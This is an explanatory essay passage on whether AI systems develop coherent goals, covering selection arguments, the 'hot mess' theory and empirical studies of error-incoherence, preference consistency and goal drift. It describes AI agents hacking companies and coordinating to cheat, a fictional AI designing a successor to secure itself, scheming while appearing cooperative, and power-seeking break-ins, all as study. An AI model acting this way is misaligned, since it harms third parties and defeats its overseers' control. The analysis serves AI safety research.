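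Competition could add to the pressure towards coherence. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of simple creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes. Some creatures' reflexes go in circles, turning one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Creatures whose reflexes never go in circles reach useful situations more often, so they leave more copies. Once they are common, they can also exploit the others, which until then had lost out only when they happened to meet a trap. The essay notes that developers mostly train AI models alone, where this pressure is weaker. Competition among companies may partly replace it, since customers will not pay for an agent that keeps abandoning their work. AI Impacts lists selection by an AI's makers as one way coherence arguments could have real effects.

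However, avoiding mistakes can slow an agent down. A commenter under the essay imagined two agents racing to finish a task. One never makes mistakes and takes 1 unit of time per step. The other takes 0.99 units per step but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The careless agent finishes first if it makes no mistakes, which has probability 0.99ᵈ over *d* steps. This is more than one half for tasks of up to 68 steps, so the careless agent wins most races on those tasks.

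The result depends on only the first agent to finish winning a prize. Suppose instead that agents are judged by the number of tasks they complete, and that a single mistake ruins a task but the agent discovers it only at the end. In a given time, the careless agent then completes 0.99ᵈ⁻¹ times as many tasks as the careful one, which is fewer whenever a task has more than one step. At 68 steps it completes about half as many. Carelessness is therefore reasonable when tasks are short or mistakes are easy to undo, but developers are trying to build agents for long tasks.

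### An AI that changes itself or builds a successor

Even if training leaves an AI with conflicting drives, the AI might later resolve the conflicts. One LessWrong contributor expects drives with long-term aims to win in the end, because they can lead the AI to plan ways of restraining the short-sighted ones, and because compromise is possible between them. Another replied that this would follow only if an AI's drives were the main influence on how it develops. Training data and surroundings may matter more, and they may reward quick results. The second contributor added that if some drives threatened the others, the others could combine against them.

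An AI can build a coherent agent without changing its own motives. In *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in the form of a story, an AI called Agent-4 has conflicting drives, much as people do. Agent-4 can't work out which of its preferences are its real goals, so it postpones the question and designs its successor around one aim, making the world safe for Agent-4.

The discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”* was mainly about this possibility. Its author argued that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly, so developers can only search for one by training, which does not produce utility maximisers. A critic answered that people or their AI systems may learn to design one directly within years, and that a crude method already exists. A designer can put a capable mind inside a loop that prompts it for plans, scores each plan against a fixed goal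 and carries out the best.

That loop is nostalgebraist's wrapper, added on purpose. It works only as well as its scoring, and the scorer may not understand the plans it has to judge. But the loop shows that even if trained systems lack fixed goals, people or machines could still choose to build systems that have them. The human case supports the critic here, because the people now building AI don't have fixed goals themselves.

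### Coherent work by an incoherent mind

Some writers think the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds, so it is a mistake to look for it inside the AI. They argue that any process that completes a long, complicated task has to aim many actions at the same result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar claim in *The Problem* (2025). It argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-oriented way, and adds that the leading companies are trying to build systems that do this because that behaviour is economically useful.

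The contributor who doubted that capability brings coherence found this more plausible than the claim about minds. Each time a language model works through a task, it produces a separate run of actions. The actions in a run may all serve one goal, while the model pursues different goals in different runs. It can stay organised through a long task without having a single purpose across tasks, just as a wedding planner can keep two hundred steps on course for one couple in May and for another in June.

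The distinction affects what we should expect a model to do between tasks. If a model had the general goal of completing tasks, it would have a reason to look for more of them or to persuade its users to supply them. The same contributor claimed that models seldom do this and mostly try to carry out the instruction they have been given. Another participant disagreed, citing experiments in which a model's behaviour seemed to depend on preferences that extended beyond the current task.

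The distinction is less reassuring for longer tasks. A wedding planner on a six-month job has to protect her budget, keep her suppliers loyal and recover from setbacks, so for those months she behaves much like someone who wants nothing else at work. An AI that ran a company for ten years under a single instruction would have something close to a fixed goal for as long as the instruction lasted. MIRI's argument is therefore a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour on long tasks, but it doesn't show that the goal would outlast the task.

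### Whether danger depends on coherence

Some researchers are reassured by signs that more intelligent systems are a "hot mess" of conflicting behaviour, since such systems seem unlikely to pursue a harmful goal relentlessly. Several critics accept the premise but do not find it reassuring. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people often sabotage themselves, yet they control the earth and the fate of gorillas depends on them. The discussion there adds that incoherence could make an AI harder to align with human aims.

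Another critic compared people with amoebas. An amoeba is probably more consistent than a person, if only because it can do so little, but people kill huge numbers of amoebas without noticing when they pour bleach down a sink. A virus has no goals and can still be deadly. In these cases the harm depends on how much something affects its surroundings and hardly at all on how consistent it is.

An incoherent AI might still be less dangerous than a coherent one of equal intelligence. One LessWrong contributor suggested restating the classic arguments about AI risk in terms of general competence, defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. If, on some scale, a new AI is twice as intelligent as the last one and 10% less coherent, its competence is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as great. Incoherence would make AI safer over time only if coherence fell faster than intelligence rose, and companies would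 be unlikely to keep selling systems that got worse at finishing their work.

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, describes how an AI could cause harm by seeking power with poor judgement. Training may give an AI a tendency to seek power without any further goal. The AI may also be excellent at tasks with checkable answers, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether a larger plan could work. It could then complete dangerous steps in a plan that has no chance of working. For example, if it broke into a hospital's computers to gain processing power for a hopeless takeover, the hospital could still lose its records. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from an AI that seeks power only when it can expect to win.

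Events in 2026 fit parts of several accounts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They also argued, put pressure on one another and chose leaders, which suggests that they did not begin with one shared purpose. Instrumental convergence predicts resource-seeking, but an agent with no goal beyond its current task also has a reason to seek resources if it wants to cheat on that task. Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack on Hugging Face, one of the hacked companies.

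Other writers think the worst danger does depend on coherence. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and are safe largely because they are weak at conceptual reasoning, the kind philosophers do about problems that no experiment or proof can settle. An AI that got better at it might work out what its scattered drives imply and start scheming, or working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Supporters of improving conceptual reasoning reply that they expect it to help safety research more than it helps scheming.

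The harm williawa describes requires an AI to scheme for months, keeping the same hidden aim across many conversations and tasks and behaving well whenever someone might be watching. If its aims changed with the context, one run could reveal what another was hiding. But an AI that breaks into a hospital's computers in one afternoon only needs to act coherently for a few hours.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AIs will have tangled motives, but thinks developers might be able to tolerate them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to act against people, even if strange drives lie behind the refusal. They don't have to give it long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the limit. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet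 many are reliable enough to use. But Carlsmith also warns that an AI with some long-term goal may look for a harmful plan that its refusals happen not to cover, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain machines more intelligent than people.

Developers can reduce both dangers by limiting what an AI can do, an approach Taylor recommends and calls option control. An AI without access to a hospital's network can't break into it, whether on impulse or as part of a scheme. Searching for a hidden long-term goal would not prevent a break-in by an AI that had no such goal.

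## What tests of language models show about their consistency

Forecasts about whether AI will have a fixed goal rest mostly on argument, but since 2023 researchers have also tested language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, for coherence. Some results suggest that models become more coherent as they become more capable, and others suggest the opposite. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the tests measure different kinds of coherence: choice consistency, consistency over time, unity of purpose and sustained organisation.

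### A survey about intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists to compare the intelligence and coherence of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the design. Four people each made a list for one category. Five people then sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. They did not know what he expected to find.

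Within each category, the entries one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those the other group ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

The weakness is that the second group's instructions combined three questions into one: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the thing's behaviour, how well that behaviour fit a consistent set of goals, and how far the thing was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that the first two questions suggest something that wants one definite thing, while the last is about parts that work against each other. The woman with a novel, a choir and a garden would do badly on the first question and well on the last.

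The six raters agreed closely about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, as we would expect if they had understood the question about coherence differently. They may also have found simple creatures easier to explain. A sea anemone does so little that a single purpose seems to explain everything it does, and by that standard the nematodes that passed GARP would probably rank as more coherent than people. The survey therefore measures roughly how far the raters thought each subject had a single purpose.

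### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on opinion. They gave a model the same task many times and asked how much of its error came from answers that varied, and how much from one wrong answer that it kept repeating. They split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

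Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a model is scored 1 if its repair of a program passes a test and 0 if it fails, and it passes in 8 of 10 attempts. Its average score of 0.8 is 0.2 short of perfect, so its squared bias is 0.04. The variance of its scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.2, and the error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. A model that failed all ten attempts would have an error-incoherence of 0, because its scores would not vary.

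When there are many tests, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. For example, two models might each fail 1% of their attempts at a set of 100 tests. If one always fails the same test and passes the other 99, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other fails each test 1% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.99. The models are equally reliable, but the first has a fixed flaw that someone could find, while the second fails unpredictably.

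Of the four senses of coherence, error-incoherence is closest to choice consistency, since it compares a model's answers to the same question. The match is inexact because error-incoherence does not check whether answers to different questions fit together, and it works only for tasks that have a right answer.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested the leading models of mid-2025, which are now well out of date: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Hägele and colleagues asked them graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, and questions about how an AI should respond to situations such as being shut down. They also asked them to make 500 repairs to real software. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. In one of the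 most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

The firm result is that, on every kind of task, models made more varied errors on the questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held within single questions. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half varied more.

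Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning may not itself make errors more varied. Instead, a model may reason for unusually long because it is already failing to solve the problem.

Larger Qwen3 models made less varied errors on easy general-knowledge questions than smaller ones did, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as varied or slightly more so. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern. In Meta's Llama 3 models, errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions did not become more varied with size. Accuracy improved with size throughout.

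In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the target on average, but their scatter shrank more slowly than their bias. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. One objection, made in the LessWrong post, is that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, so they don't model an AI that can reach the target but aims elsewhere.

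Combining answers reduces the variance, as statistical theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. With *E* answers in a group, the variance falls to 1/*E* of its original size and the bias stays the same:

Error-incoherence = (Variance / E) / (Bias² + Variance / E)

If the squared bias and the variance are both 0.1, a single answer has an error-incoherence of 0.5. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01, so the error-incoherence falls to 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09. Averaging would not have corrected the error of Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, who kept pricing the riskier bet higher however often he tried. It is also of little use once an agent acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

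### The critics and the reply

One objection in the LessWrong post is that a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent. In the post's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it is hardly ever wrong. The repair test shows that the problem is more general. When there is only one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing once in 100 attempts to passing 99 times becomes more "incoherent", with its score rising from 0.01 to 0.99. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves would also vary from game to game.

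Question difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning. Models reason for longer on harder questions, where even a capable model may often have to guess. On easy questions, it may know nearly all the answers and get the rest wrong because of fixed misconceptions. That difference would be enough to produce the trend. One commenter thought it obvious that harder questions would produce more haphazard mistakes, but they don't necessarily do so, because a model that simply failed more often at every test would have a lower error-incoherence.

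Comparing long and short answers to the same question helps to rule this out, but leaves another possible explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer arguments would then lead to more varied answers no matter who made them.

One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. This property differs from how few errors a model makes, and from whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other. The same author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The authors revised the paper and their summary to say "error-incoherence" instead.

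Hägele and colleagues still defend the measure. Developers already work to reduce the total error, and the researchers want to know what the remaining failures will look like. If a powerful model seldom fails and its failures have nothing in common, it is at least not pursuing the same wrong goal each time. That inference is reasonable for observed failures, but a scheming AI would try not to fail during tests, so its errors might not reveal its hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues accept that their need for well-defined right answers limits what they can conclude about hidden goals.

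### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

Tests of choice consistency don't need a right answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula came as close as possible to the model's choices:

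P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns the difference into a probability, which is one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. If the formula predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, one ranking with some noise describes the language model well.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted to a model's choices predicted those choices better for larger models. The chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes also fell with size, to below 1% in the largest models. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. This is better evidence of a stored ranking than choices alone,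 just as recordings from a worm's neurons revealed more than its feeding did.

Later studies also found few cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between portfolios. Transitivity ranged from 0.957 in a small Qwen model to a perfect 1 in a large Llama model and in OpenAI's leading ones. However, some models that nearly always expressed a definite preference did not treat two identical portfolios alike.

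Most such studies ask models which option they would prefer but don't then give them that option. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the option they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of professional work. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences.

Some of that trend may come from a simpler fault, a bias towards whichever of two options came first or whichever came second, which was strong in several models. If a model always picks the first option and the researchers shuffle the order, its choices are effectively random and often form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the trend weakened for the questions and was no longer detectable for the professional work. They prefer the full results because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the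 cause. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but a model that learns to ignore the order of the options has not necessarily acquired more orderly values.

How much inconsistency a test should allow is partly a matter of choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asks models whether breaking one moral principle is worse than breaking another, applies two standards. For every pair of principles, a model's choices must agree with a single ranking of all seven at least half the time under the weaker standard, and at least nine times in ten under the stricter one.

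### Rankings that change with the question

Fitting a ranking to a fixed list of outcomes may be too easy a test. Suppose a model would rather a village get a medicine that eases an illness than a new library, and would rather it get a cure than the medicine. If the model also prefers the library to the cure, its preferences are circular. Mazeika and colleagues would find this only if all three outcomes were on their list.

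In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) deliberately looked for such cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a more attractive version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a less attractive one. The table shows how often six models kept to this order through all seven versions.

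| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The average across all 16 configurations was about 60%. When the models saw two versions side by side, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could identify the more attractive version. Larger models did not reliably do better, as the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model outperformed the largest. Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped the smallest most.

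The test is strict, because a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, a model would get all six right about 61% of the time. So an average of 60% is compatible with mostly orderly preferences. Ajayi and colleagues also used a less strict measure, and on it every model's choices came close to an orderly curve. Failures were most common on subjects such as religion and personal freedom, and least common on saving lives and species. The models may be reproducing disagreements among the people whose writing they learned from.

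Changing the answer options can have a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison between countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral answer in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

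Forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks, as it can with people. If a model is indifferent between two countries but their names always bias its answer slightly in the same direction, a forced choice will turn that bias into an orderly ranking. But a neutral answer could also be misleading. Developers train models to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny a preference when asked about it directly.

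Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five models, changing only the order of the possible answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between two countries' populations. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' letters, and some ratings changed considerably when the models were asked to give reasons first. They conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked. Slovic reached a similar conclusion about people, and in both cases many of the answers were consistent as long as the method of asking stayed the same.

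### Whether a ranking gives a model a purpose

A language model that optimises for the outcomes it ranks highly should work harder when good work would bring one of them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving lives in various countries or adopting various policies. The rankings were orderly and correctly predicted about 94% of choices not used to fit them.

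Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told each model that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which was which.

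| Difference between the two versions | How often the first one won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Plea to do its best or no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows help to rule out simple explanations. The models could do better work when urged to, and the judges could recognise it. The models also took account of what the sponsor would fund, since they did worse work when it was something harmful.

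A ranking can still influence what a model says outside a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named the outcome they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But naming a favourite is much closer to ranking than writing a good translation is. Plenty of people could rank a dozen charities consistently and write no better when their favourite stood to gain. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that a consistent ranking of outcomes need not guide the rest of an agent's work, but it does not show that models are less coherent than people.

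The preferences that Wang and colleagues found don't suggest a single purpose either. Models were more willing to do extra work inventing metaphors than alphabetising words. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and almost always preferred questions that let them write the kind of reflective essay they produce when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues point out that training does not obviously explain these preferences, since developers reward models for doing dull work well. More capable models had a stronger aversion to tedious work and more orderly preferences.

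### Keeping a long task going

Language models have quickly become better at staying organised over long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes. Later models can complete much longer tasks.

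Suppose a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of a task. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of making one in each hour, and would have to cut that chance to about 7% to reach a ten-hour horizon. This calculation is rough, because real agents can notice mistakes and recover from them. But an agent that kept losing track of what it was doing could not finish ten-hour tasks half the time.

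This does not contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with more varied errors. Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can grow while the total shrinks. A model that used to fail most long tasks in the same way may now fail fewer of them, but in a different way each time.

A long time horizon in METR's tests also does not show that a model has one lasting aim. Each task comes with its own instructions and ends when the work is done, so a model with no aim beyond the task would get the same results.

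A commenter under the LessWrong post distinguished two things that people confuse here. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to combine many actions towards some result. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent organises its parts compared with how well it could organise them. In the commenter's example, Google can do far more than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less well coordinated for its size. The experts in the 2023 survey may have been judging something like relative coherence, while METR measures something closer to absolute coherence. If so, both can be right about the trends they found.

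### Keeping a goal under pressure

Consistency over time is harder to test in a language model, because most experiments ask each question in a new conversation and no time passes between them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a curve in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, as people's answers often do. Like present bias, this pattern can lead an agent to reverse an earlier choice. But the model answered at only one moment, so the experiment did not test whether it would abandon a plan.

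In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then put them in situations that pushed them towards competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. But all the models drifted to some extent, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in their recent history. This is a little like Chater's account of people, in which the mind follows its own precedents rather than a stored goal. The models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how long today's agents can keep to a goal.
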